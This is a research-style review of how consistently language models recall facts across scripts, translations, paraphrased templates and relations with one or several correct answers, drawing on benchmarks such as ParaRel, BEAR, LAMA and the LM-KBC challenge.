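In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) changed the script of people's names and kept the rest of the question the same. They collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each linking a person's canonical name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Each name had an established form in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. The models had to decide whether the two names belonged to the same person. This table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that they did.

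| Language of the question | Both names in Devanagari | One name in each script | Both names in Latin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5% | 29–35% | 35.1% |
| Hindi | 16.4% | 45–52% | 41.1% |
| English | 28.2% | 61–66% | 56.3% |

The model was strongly inclined to answer "no", rejecting at least 98.6% of false pairs in every case. Much of the gap between scripts comes from this inclination. On 120 held-out pairs in Devanagari with Marathi questions, adding the same constant to every "yes" score raised the average accuracy on true and false pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%, so the model's scores distinguished true from false pairs better than its answers did.

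Some of that information may be about spelling rather than people. A classifier that compared only the letters and words of the two names reached 93.3% on the same pairs. When Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar names, its score fell to 79.6%, while one that used the model's internal vectors still reached 90.8%.

The ability to tell true pairs from false ones also declined somewhat, but much less than the accuracy figures suggest. In a version with 374 of the same people, their names written in Malayalam, a south Indian language with its own script, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 5.3% of true pairs. It still scored a random true pair above a random false one 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% in Latin script.

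A familiar spelling seems to matter more than the alphabet or the number of tokens, although the model splits Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens as Latin ones. Gopal and colleagues used five automatic systems to convert the Devanagari names into Latin letters. This cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but didn't reliably improve the answers. Using each person's usual Latin spelling, which the automatic systems had produced for less than 5% of names, restored the results for Latin names almost exactly. The effect of familiar spelling fits the evidence from English aliases that surface frequency can matter as well as entity frequency.

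The effect also varies between models. With Marathi questions, the gap between the two scripts was 25.8 points for Mistral-Small-24B but 6.9 for Sarvam-M-24B, a related model adapted for Indian languages. However, Sarvam-M also accepted about a third of the false pairs in Devanagari, so its gap was smaller partly because it was more inclined to answer "yes".

Pythia-12B's answers about English aliases showed that a model's ability to match names can be a poor guide to its recall of facts. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, came closer to testing recall. They took English statements with the object missing, replaced the subject's name with its form in 52 other languages, and compared the model's most probable completions with those for the all-English statement. Agreement was lower for names in non-Latin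 scripts. In Llama 3 and in XLM-R, a multilingual model related to BERT, script mattered more than language family or region.

With Arabic and Tamil names, agreement was close to that for statements with no subject. This suggests that the models got little information from the names, though an Arabic name in an English sentence is also unusual input. Ai and colleagues did not check whether the completions were correct. They also tried transliterating Arabic and Bengali names into Latin letters, which helped two models but made little difference to two others whose training had explicitly linked equivalent words across languages.

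In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy for the reverse swap, which puts an English name into a question in another language. They asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, then either replaced the subject's name with the English one or added the English name in brackets.

| Model | Original question | English name instead | English name added |
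|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 54% | 56% |

Replacing the name removed about a seventh of Llama's errors and a fifth of OLMo's. These averages include languages such as French and Dutch, which write many names as English does, and the gains were larger in non-Latin scripts. Most errors still remained, so an unfamiliar name is only one reason why models fail in other languages.

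Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could translate the names on their own. They scored each pair of languages by dividing the number of facts a model got right in both by the number it got right in at least one. In every model, the correlation between this score and the ability to translate subjects' names was above 0.7. Models probably do better on both measures in languages with more training text, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the swap. Being able to translate names also did not ensure that a model recalled a fact in both languages. Llama-3.1-8B could translate the subject or the object in at least one direction in 99% of cases, but recalled the fact in both languages in only 60%.

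The effect persists in models that reason before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to begin their reasoning with the key entity's name in its source language. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, this added 2.5 points on questions that crossed scripts and almost nothing on the others.

RedirectQA tests factual recall with both common and rare English aliases, but none of these studies does the same with forms of a name in another script.

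### Translated questions

Fully translated tests are much more common. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, translated ParaRel's templates from English into 45 other languages and took the names from Wikidata. They measured pairwise consistency between paraphrases within each language, not agreement between languages. Average consistency was 43% for both multilingual BERT and XLM-R, and English was among the highest-scoring languages. These are some of the results for multilingual BERT, using templates without a final full stop.

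| Language | Pairs with the same answer | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 35% | 28% |
| Japanese | 52% | 15% | 10% |
| Chinese | 51% | 27% | 20% |

Japanese scored almost as high as English on consistency, partly because the model kept repeating the same common wrong answer. Small details such as punctuation also affected the scores. Adding full stops raised consistency to 55% in Japanese and lowered it to 46% in Chinese.

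To compare answers between languages, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a score called RankC. The model ranks the same list of k candidate answers in each language. If Pⱼ is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common, the score for one question is

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ, where wⱼ = e^(k−j) / (e^(k−1) + e^(k−2) + … + 1).

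The weights fall quickly, so the top of the ranking matters most. With three candidates they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a model ranks the candidates London, Paris, Rome in English but Paris, London, Rome in Greek, then P₁ is 0 and P₂ and P₃ are 1. The score is about 0.33, even though the top answers differ. RankC for a pair of languages is the average score over all questions.

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to be independent of accuracy, and researchers still use it, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). But RankC doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two random rankings of ten candidates, about the average number in Qi and colleagues' test, would score about 16%. BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model from 2022, averaged 25% across language pairs.

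Across 53 languages, RankC correlated at 0.61 to 0.65 with the share of tokens two languages have in common, and at 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely related they are. Sharing a script helps mainly because it allows names and other words to share tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Russian and Ukrainian both use Cyrillic and were BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair, but the Russian and Ukrainian versions of a question about where David Cameron worked had few tokens in common, and the model answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian.

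Shared names do not always make a model's answers consistent across languages. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM-3b in English so that it would associate Steve Jobs with Microsoft, then compared its scores for Apple and Microsoft in other languages. The change carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English, but the model still scored Apple higher in Hungarian and Greek. The names had the same tokens in all these languages, so something other than the names must have limited the transfer.

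Translated answers cause scoring problems as well. *PolyFact* (2026) describes how a model may give the right answer in English when the question is in another language. Wikidata often lists only a Latin-script name for an entity, so a test may reject a correct answer in the local script.

### Correcting the grammar

Inserting a name into a translated template often produces an ungrammatical sentence. In Russian, the verb in "was born" must agree with the person's gender, so a masculine template is wrong for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* compares such templates with translations of whole sentences for Llama-2-7B. The model had to rank the correct object above up to 50 wrong ones.

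| Language | Template | GPT-4o-mini translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 54.5% | 58.6% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |

Google's translations gave the largest gains, but besides changing the grammar, Google could choose its own form of a name and sometimes added a clarification, such as that "The Pianist" is a film. GPT-4o-mini had to use the names from Wikidata, so its results better indicate the effect of grammar and wording. With its translations, scores rose by only three to four points in Russian and Czech and by almost nothing in Ukrainian, and they fell in Croatian.

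Some of the original templates had the wrong meaning as well as bad grammar. The Czech template for capital cities, for example, used the word for financial capital. Using Google's translation instead raised the score for naming a country's capital from 52% to 89%, so a researcher who used the original template would have greatly underestimated the model's ability to name capitals.

Different forms of a name in the same script had little effect. Russian Wikidata lists people with the surname first, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", which sounds bureaucratic. Google's translations usually put the names in the normal order, and scores rose by one to six points depending on the relation. In Chinese, the change did involve script. Accuracy rose from 2% to 5.9%, mostly because Google kept the Latin spelling of a name or added it in brackets, which was similar to the swap to English names.

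### Fact frequency in each language

A model may also fail in another language because its training data rarely contained the fact in that language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), the group that tested English names in other languages, studied this in a second paper, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points during its training. They estimated how often each fact appeared in the training data in each language by counting the Dolma documents that contain both its subject and its object in that language.

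By the end of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact, across all the languages together. This correlation describes average recall at each frequency and is much less informative about individual facts. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In Arabic, the best threshold classified 83% of facts correctly, but predicting that the model would fail on every fact would have been almost exactly as accurate. The model recalled only 210 of the 1,197 Arabic facts, and 209 of those 210 were below the threshold.

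Liu and colleagues attribute most of these unexpected successes to transfer from English. The model's internal vectors for a question and its English equivalent were closer together in these cases than for rare facts it got wrong. But many of the successes were in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where guessing often works.

Some evidence also suggests that knowledge transfers between languages that share a script. Accuracy kept improving late into training in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet. It levelled off early in Greek, which is related to English but has its own script. Languages with the same script also agreed more with each other. However, the agreement score is again the number of facts right in both languages divided by the number right in either, so it depends heavily on accuracy. OLMo-7B was right about 80%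 of the time in English and 18% in Arabic, so the score for this pair could not exceed about 22%, even if every fact it recalled in Arabic was also right in English.

Removing facts from the training text is a more direct way to test for transfer. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), the researchers removed particular facts from the Persian text used to continue a model's training, then tested whether it could still answer in Persian from what it had learned in English. After they also ruled out easy guesses, only a small fraction of the facts carried over. Most of these were about subjects common in the English text, and the model did hardly better than chance on facts about rarely mentioned subjects. The researchers suggest that the difference in script may be one reason, since Persian and English names share no tokens, but testing a single pair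 of languages can't separate the effect of script from that of other differences between them.

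## Why some single-answer relations are answered more consistently than others

BERT-large gave matching answers in 92% of paraphrase pairs for the relation "capital of" but in only 44% for "owned by". Elazar and colleagues found that this rate averaged 61% across the 31 single-answer relations in ParaRel, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Each relation is meant to have one correct object per subject, so the number of correct answers can't explain the difference.

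Some of the difference comes from how well the model knows the facts, and some comes from the test. Models are more consistent when the subject's name reveals the answer and when the paraphrases are similar. Whether a relation is one-to-one or many-to-one has no proven effect of its own. Models answer questions about one-to-one relations more accurately in some tests, but this advantage disappeared in a test with more popular subjects and fewer possible answers.

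### Larger models and models that look facts up

To check whether newer models had the same problem, Hagström and colleagues used ParaRel*, their cleaned-up version of the test. It has 21,830 facts in 30 relations and leaves out any subject that appeared more than once in a relation.

They compared BERT with Meta's LLaMA models and with Atlas, a model that retrieves 20 passages from Wikipedia before it answers.

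| Model | Pairwise consistency | Standard deviation across relations | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60% | 23 points | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA-7B | 67% | 18 points | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA-13B | 68% | 17 points | 70% | 39% |
| LLaMA-33B | 70% | 17 points | 75% | 42% |
| LLaMA-65B | 71% | 16 points | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas-base | 74% | 15 points | 80% | 42% |
| Atlas-large | 77% | 14 points | 81% | 47% |

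Each doubling in the size of LLaMA added only about one point of consistency. The spread between relations narrowed but remained large. Atlas-base was more consistent than LLaMA-65B, which has about 200 times as many parameters. Without retrieved passages, the consistency of Atlas-base fell to 60% and its accuracy to 41%, though its developers had not trained it to work without them.

Wording still affects a model's answers when it retrieves passages. On average, about half of the passages Atlas-base retrieved for two paraphrases of a question were the same. When Hagström and colleagues gave it the same relevant passages for every paraphrase, consistency rose from 74% to 79%, while accuracy stayed at 80%. About a fifth of the pairs of paraphrases still got different answers, so wording must also affect how the model uses the passages. Giving it the same irrelevant passages for every paraphrase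 lowered consistency to around 60%.

Newer models also change their answers. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that rewording changed whether the answer was right in up to 23% of cases, or slightly more. These rates combine many kinds of question, so they don't show which relations models answer least consistently. The results by relation in this section come from models released by early 2024, and the differences between relations may be smaller in current models.

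Elazar and colleagues found that consistency correlates with accuracy, at 0.82 for BERT-large and 0.67 for RoBERTa-base. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that gives the one correct answer to every paraphrase of a question is also consistent. But it also suggests that BERT scores high on capitals because it has learned these facts well.

### Few, uneven or overlapping answers

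Guessing produces more matching answers when a relation has few possible answers or one very common answer. *BEAR* gives an extreme example from LAMA's continent relation, where the correct answer is Antarctica for 72% of subjects. The subjects include many small islands near Antarctica that few people write about. A model that guessed independently for each wording and named Antarctica 72% of the time would give matching answers for at least 52% of pairs of wordings.

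Guessing a relation's most common answer can't explain why BERT did so well on capitals. Petroni and colleagues calculated that always giving that answer would be right for 1.8% of LAMA's one-to-one facts, such as capitals, and 24% of its many-to-one facts. BERT-large was right for 74.5% and 34.2% respectively, so it did better on the relations where guessing would work less often.

Hagström and colleagues compared pairwise consistency with and without four features of the test that might affect it.

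| Feature | BERT-large, with / without | LLaMA-65B, with / without | Atlas-large, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers overlap in meaning | 51% / 67% | 67% / 74% | 78% / 77% |
| Subject's name resembles the answer | 81% / 55% | 86% / 76% | 88% / 79% |
| Answer is awkward in the template | 45% / 59% | 43% / 68% | 55% / 71% |
| One of the two templates is awkward | 48% / 72% | 62% / 77% | 73% / 84% |

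The evidence on overlapping candidate answers, such as a city and its country, is the weakest because it compares 12 relations with 18 others. Atlas-large was about equally consistent in both groups, perhaps because the retrieved passages led it to answer at one level of detail.

Some of the facts may also have more than one correct answer. A company can have several owners, for example, so two different answers to an "owned by" question may both be right. *BEAR* reports that 35 of 100 facts checked from LAMA had several correct answers, although LAMA also includes multi-answer relations. The classification of relations is uncertain too. Petroni and colleagues counted two one-to-one, 23 many-to-one and 16 many-to-many relations in LAMA, but *BEAR* cites a later count of none, seven and 34. Nobody has shown how much multiple correct answers contribute to the 44%.

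### Guessing from the subject's name

The easiest facts to guess are those where the entity's name contains the answer, such as the maker of the Nokia N9. In nine relations with many such facts, BERT-large was 26 points more consistent when the name resembled the answer. The gap was only 10 points for LLaMA-65B, mostly because it was much more consistent than BERT-large on the other facts. Both models were compared within the same relations, so this is better evidence than the comparison of overlapping candidates. But products named after their makers may also be better known, which could explain part of the gap.

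Names can give subtler clues. A model may answer that someone with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian, and often be right. *E-BERT* (2019) describes a version of LAMA that leaves out such facts. To find them, the researchers asked BERT in which language each part of a person's name is common. If BERT answered "French" for either "Jean" or "Marais", they removed the question about the language Jean Marais spoke. They also removed facts where the answer appeared in the subject's name.

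*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists results for six models on the Wikidata questions, with and without the facts that have helpful names. Accuracy was six to nine points lower without those facts. CoLAKE's accuracy, for instance, fell from 28.8% to 20.4%. The remaining facts could also be harder for other reasons, but the drop is large for models that were right less than a third of the time to begin with.

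A model can give consistent answers even about people who don't exist. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, put invented names into ParaRel's templates for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They looked for answers that the name or the template could explain and that were among the three most probable for at least five paraphrases. For the larger Llama 2 model, they collected 9,224 such prompt-answer pairs, covering 2,062 facts that the model could not have learned because they were invented.

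These cases were chosen to study guessing, so the numbers don't show how common guessing is. An answer in the model's top three also isn't necessarily the one it would give. Still, the result shows that agreement between paraphrases is weak evidence of a stored fact, especially for relations such as citizenship and native language, where a name is a strong clue to the answer.

The same problem affects some research on how models retrieve facts. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right and that Meng and colleagues had used for causal tracing. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on clues of this kind and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. When they traced only facts the model had probably memorised, MLPs in the middle layers were again important. Guesses depended more on late MLPs at the last token. Two equally consistent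 answers can therefore come from different processes.

### Templates that favour certain answers

A template can make some answers more likely whatever the subject is. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested this with BERT-large. They built a new set of facts for LAMA's 41 relations in which every answer to a relation was equally common, then compared the model's answers on this set with its answers on LAMA's original facts.

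| | LAMA | Evenly spread answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48% | 8% |
| Facts for which BERT gave one of its five most common answers | 58% | 52% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT kept giving the same few answers even though the correct ones had become far more varied. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded the probability BERT assigned to each answer. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with how often BERT gave each answer when the prompt included the subject.

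They concluded that BERT was mostly guessing from the template, with only moderate guidance from the subject. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may appear, because it compares the overall mix of answers. A model could give "London" too often and still use the subject to decide when to give it. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts fact by fact, with the subject visible and with it hidden. The correct answer's ranks under the two conditions had a correlation of only 0.32, and the template alone produced the correct answer 5% of the time. The subject clearly matters, but the template also has an effect.

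After further training on other facts about the same relations, the model guessed the correct answer without seeing the subject 13% to 16% of the time. Templates chosen for high accuracy can have a similar advantage. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, Cao and colleagues report 11% accuracy with "[X] used to work in [Y]" and 40% with "[X] was born in [Y]". The second template expresses the wrong relation, but the answers it makes more likely happen to match those in the data better.

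Template bias can either raise or lower consistency. If all the paraphrases for a relation favour the same city, a model that has learned nothing about the subject will give that city every time. If they favour different cities, its answer may change from one paraphrase to the next. Two relations could therefore have quite different consistency scores even if a model has learned both equally well. Cao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and ranks, so their figures don't show how much of the spread in consistency across ParaRel's relations comes from template bias.

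### Awkward wording and larger changes of wording

Many of ParaRel's sentences are slightly ungrammatical because a program inserted the names, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun", which lacks "the". LLaMA-65B was 25 points less consistent on facts whose answers cause this kind of error than on other facts in the same three relations. The gap for BERT-large was 14 points, so the larger and more accurate model was no less sensitive to the problem, but three relations are too few to establish a trend.

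Awkward templates had a similar effect in six relations. Consistency was 11 to 24 points lower when one template in a pair was awkward than when neither was. Hagström and colleagues also report much lower scores for pairs where both templates were awkward, but with standard deviations of about 0.7. Six scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation that large, so those figures probably contain an error.

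A person would understand all of these sentences, so the changed answers show a real weakness in the models. Neither awkward wording nor overlapping candidates explains the contrast between capitals and owners. "Capital of" is one of the six relations with awkward templates, because of apostrophes in wordings such as "[Y]'s capital". "Owned by" is not among those six, or among the 12 relations with overlapping candidates.

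Consistency may depend more on how much the wording differs between templates. Elazar and colleagues used software to analyse the grammatical links between subject and object in each template. They then selected pairs of templates that differed only in syntax, and pairs with the same syntax and word choice that differed only in small ways, such as "is developed by" and "was developed by".

| Model | Only the syntax differs | Same syntax and words |
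|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 67.5% | 78.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 51.7% | 67.3% |

BERT-large changed its answer in about a fifth of pairs even when they differed by as little as a change of tense. Both of its scores are above its overall average of 61%, which suggests that changing the words affects its answers more than changing the syntax. But the pairs come from different sets of relations, and Elazar and colleagues give no separate score for word changes alone.

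The capital relation shows how much a change of words can matter. The templates that they and Hagström and colleagues print for it all contain the word "capital". *BEAR* gives the accuracy of the smaller BERT model on the same relation with three wordings:

- "[X] is the capital of [Y]": 63%
- "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]": 20%
- "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]": 65%

The drop from 63% to 20% means that at least 43% of the answers changed between the first two wordings. Only a few countries have their government outside the official capital, far too few to explain this. If ParaRel had included more wordings like the second one, BERT's score on capitals would probably have been well below 92%. The Llama 2 models did not show this drop between the two wordings.

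*BEAR* suggests that BERT did badly because it learned mainly from Wikipedia, which has a limited range of writing styles. Yang and colleagues similarly attribute inconsistency to the uneven frequency of different wordings in the training text. If so, a model should be most consistent on relations that its training text expresses in many ways, or on relations where the test uses only common wordings. This is plausible and would explain why Llama 2, whose training text was much more varied, could handle the wording "governmental seat".

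Elazar and colleagues found, however, that BERT was more consistent than RoBERTa, which was trained on more varied text. They suggest that RoBERTa's additional sources may have contradicted Wikipedia or made the model forget some facts. Some of ParaRel's templates came from Wikipedia, which could also have helped BERT. None of these explanations is based on counts of how often each wording appears in the training text, so the effect of varied wording on particular relations remains unmeasured.

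Some paraphrases also give more information than others. LAMA's template "[X] plays [Y]" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a musical instrument. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new paraphrases from a description of each relation, and these do mention instruments. A model that answers "football" to LAMA's template and "piano" to a new paraphrase may have interpreted both correctly.

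### One-to-one and many-to-one relations compared

LAMA gives some support to the claim that models do better on one-to-one relations, since every model that Petroni and colleagues tested was more accurate on them. But LAMA has only two such relations, each with a single template. *BEAR* provides a much better comparison, with 14 one-to-one relations. It puts each candidate answer into a complete sentence, and the model's answer is the candidate whose sentence the model assigns the highest probability. *BEAR* also spreads the answers to each relation evenly and excludes subjects whose names reveal the answer.

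The test has two versions. These are the results for Llama-2-13B, averaged over three templates per relation.

| Version | One-to-one accuracy | Many-to-one accuracy | Random guessing, one-to-one / many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (40,916 facts) | 54.3% | 41.2% | 0.5% / 2.7% |
| Small (7,731 facts) | 66.5% | 67.0% | 1.7% / 5.1% |

Other models followed the same pattern. In the large version, 21 of the 22 models were more accurate on one-to-one relations, but in the small version only three were. Correcting for random guessing makes little difference to either comparison.

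The advantage in the large version therefore can't come from uneven answers or from names that contain the answer. It disappears in the small version, which has fewer candidate answers, leaves out 18 of the 64 many-to-one relations, and excludes entities with few Wikipedia page views. This suggests that the advantage depends on which facts and relations the test includes.

One-to-one relations may still have an advantage that the choice of subjects hid. For the many-to-one relations in the small version, the researchers chose the subjects with the most page views, but for the one-to-one relations they chose subjects at random. A fair comparison would match the two classes for popularity and number of candidates.

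A small study of GPT2-Medium suggests that models may process some one-to-one relations differently from relations where several inputs can share an answer. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes a pattern in which the entity in the question first becomes a likely next token in the model's intermediate layers, and the answer then replaces it. This pattern appeared on average in three additional one-to-one tasks but not in three tasks with shared answers. Six tasks are too few to separate the effect of being one-to-one from other differences between the tasks, and the study doesn't show that answers produced this way are more stable across paraphrases.

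*BEAR* also measures accuracy, not consistency. Its average scores for Llama-2-13B differ little between templates for either class, but individual answers can change while the average stays the same. The high consistency on capitals was therefore found for only one well-known relation with similar paraphrases, and the broader claim about one-to-one relations remains unproven.

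## Relations with several correct answers

There is only weak evidence that language models are much less consistent on relations with several correct answers, because the usual scores count two different correct answers as inconsistent. A model that can name all of a country's neighbours can score far below one that can name only one and always repeats it. On tests that require the complete list, models do very well on some of these relations, such as land borders, and very badly on others, such as award winners.

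### Two different right answers

Elazar and colleagues list BERT-large's answers to three wordings of a question about Albania, which borders Greece, Kosovo, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

| Wording | BERT-large's answer | Borders Albania? |
|---|---|---|
| Albania shares border with [blank] | Greece | Yes |
| [blank] borders with Albania | Turkey | No |
| [blank] shares the border with Albania | Kosovo | Yes |

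The three answers, Greece, Kosovo and Turkey, all differ, so pairwise consistency is zero. But only Turkey is a mistake. Greece and Kosovo both border Albania, so those two answers don't contradict each other. The expected answer in the test data was Serbia, which borders Albania only if Kosovo counts as part of Serbia. Checking against that answer alone would mark all three as wrong.

Even complete knowledge doesn't guarantee matching answers. Suppose a model knows all k correct answers and picks one at random for each wording. Each answer then has a probability of 1/k, so the formula for agreement between guesses gives an expected share of matching pairs of

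k × (1/k)² = 1/k.

The model's score is 25% for Albania, which has four neighbours, and 11% for Germany, which has nine. The same model would score 100% on a relation with only one correct answer.

Real models usually favour some answers over others, which raises the score. If a model names one of Albania's neighbours 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, its answers will match in 52% of pairs (0.49 + 0.03). The score can also fall below 1/k if different wordings favour different answers, as with Greece and Kosovo.

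In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati (2023) tested models on number sequences that can continue in more than one correct way. Average consistency was between 67% and 82%, far above what random choice would give, but the models still usually gave substantial probability to the alternatives. *MAQA* (2024) likewise shows a model dividing its probability among the correct answers to a factual question, including Italy, Spain and Greece.

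Developers also use agreement between repeated answers to estimate a model's confidence, so having several correct answers affects these estimates too. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct became more accurate as the number of correct answers rose, but most methods of estimating its confidence gave lower values. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) proposes estimating whether a model can reliably give an adequate answer, even if its answers differ.

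### Determinism in ParaRel

For the seven ParaRel relations with several correct answers, Elazar and colleagues report a measure they call determinism instead of consistency. They calculate it the same way as pairwise consistency. A database with several results for a query should return them in the same order every time, so a model that works like a database should always put the same answer first.

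| Model | Determinism, seven multi-answer relations | Consistency, 31 single-answer relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 52.9% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.6% | 52.1% |

They warn that the two columns are not comparable because they cover different relations. The choice of relations could easily produce gaps of this size. BERT-large's scores have a standard deviation of 23 points across single-answer relations. If they vary as much across multi-answer relations, the average for a random set of seven would have a standard error of 23/√7, or about 9 points, which is more than the gap of 8.

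Even without this warning, the drop from 61% to 53% is modest, and an unknown part of it comes from pairs with two different correct answers. Mistakes probably account for some of the mismatches too, since Petroni and colleagues found that models were very inaccurate on some relations, particularly many-to-many ones. Determinism can't distinguish mismatches between two correct answers from mismatches caused by mistakes.

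### Fairer ways to score the answers

The simplest correction is to count two different answers as inconsistent only if at least one is wrong. In the Albania example, Greece and Kosovo then count as consistent, but pairing either with Turkey is still inconsistent.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on two relations, one with a single correct answer and one with four. On the second, it chooses evenly among the four each time. If its errors in different wordings are independent, both answers will be right in 81% of pairs for each relation. On the single-answer relation, two right answers always match, so pairwise consistency is at least 81%. On the four-answer relation, they match only a quarter of the time, so consistency is about 20%, plus any repeated wrong answers. If a pair counts as inconsistent only when its answers differ and at least one is wrong, consistency is at least 81%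 for both relations.

This correction can inflate the score, because a guess is more likely to be right when a question has many correct answers. A model that picks at random from 40 countries will name one of Germany's nine neighbours nine times as often as it will name the correct answer to a question that has only one. The score therefore still needs a baseline for guessing. It also needs a complete list of correct answers, because a correct answer missing from the list will be counted as a change to a wrong one.

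Another approach is to ask for all the correct answers and compare the lists. Suppose a model gives these lists of Albania's neighbours for two wordings:

- Greece, Kosovo, Montenegro
- Greece, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Turkey

The two lists name five different countries between them and share two, so their overlap is 40%. This overlap measures consistency, and it would be 100% if the model gave the complete list both times, however many neighbours there were. Unlike determinism, it ignores the order of the answers.

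Accuracy needs separate scores. Precision is the share of the listed answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that are on the list. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The list with three countries has a precision of 100%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 86%. The list with four has 75% for all three scores. Comparing both lists with the correct answers also shows what kind of inconsistency occurred. Of the three countries that appear in only one list, Montenegro and North Macedonia are correct answers that the other list omits, while Turkey is a false answer.

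Matching names is harder with lists because one answer may contain several unmatched aliases. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) first compares names after removing differences in capital letters, spacing and final punctuation. A language model then judges any names that still don't match, with instructions to accept aliases and translations but reject different entities with similar names. Giving a list is also a different task from giving one answer, and sometimes a much harder one. For example, a model that can name a Nobel laureate however the question is worded may still be unable to name all of them.

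### Results from the LM-KBC challenge

The yearly LM-KBC competition tests how well language models can list every correct object for a given subject and relation. There may be none, one or many. In 2025, every team had to use Qwen3-8B without searching for information or training the model further. *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models* (Albert-Roulhac, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored an average F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.21 for the organisers' baseline.

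A successor competition in 2026 used the same six relations and allowed models with up to 32 billion parameters. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes an entry based on Mistral-Small-24B. These are the F1 scores on the two test sets.

| Relation | Correct answers per subject | Qwen3-8B, 2025 | Mistral-Small-24B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a land border with | None or more | 0.89 | 0.95 |
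| City of death | None or one | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Trades at stock exchange | None or more | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Area | One number | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Capacity of a venue | One number | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Award won by | Up to hundreds | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Land borders, a relation with several correct answers, had the highest score in both years. City of death, which has at most one correct answer, scored much lower. Awards were among the hardest relations, but so was venue capacity, where the answer is a single number. The number of correct answers therefore doesn't predict the score on its own, though very long lists are clearly difficult.

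The relations also differ in how well known their subjects are. The border questions are about countries, which many texts describe, while the questions about deaths include much less famous people. Each test included only ten awards. The improvement between the years doesn't all come from the larger model, because the 2026 scoring accepted aliases while the 2025 scoring required the exact name.

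F1 measures accuracy, but Albert-Roulhac's method also gives some indication of how stable the lists were. It asked each question 20 times with different worked examples, then kept the names that appeared in enough of the answers. One illustration uses four lists of countries that border the United States:

- Canada, Mexico
- Mexico
- Canada
- Canada, Panama

Canada appears in three lists and Mexico in two, so keeping every name that appears in at least half the lists gives the correct answer. Comparing whole lists would find no agreement, because no two are identical.

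Albert-Roulhac chose the required share of the 20 answers for each relation by testing which share gave the best F1. It was 50% for land borders, 35% for stock exchanges and 10% for awards. The low share for awards suggests that many correct winners appeared in just a few of the answers. This evidence is indirect and comes from repeated samples of the same wording, not from paraphrases.

The award questions also reveal a real inconsistency. When Albert-Roulhac asked Qwen3-8B who had won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, it named Gerty Cori in all five attempts, but when asked which women had won it, the model named her in none of five. Cori was a woman, so she belongs on both lists, and omitting her can't be a harmless choice between correct answers. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can have a fact and still leave it out of a list where it belongs.

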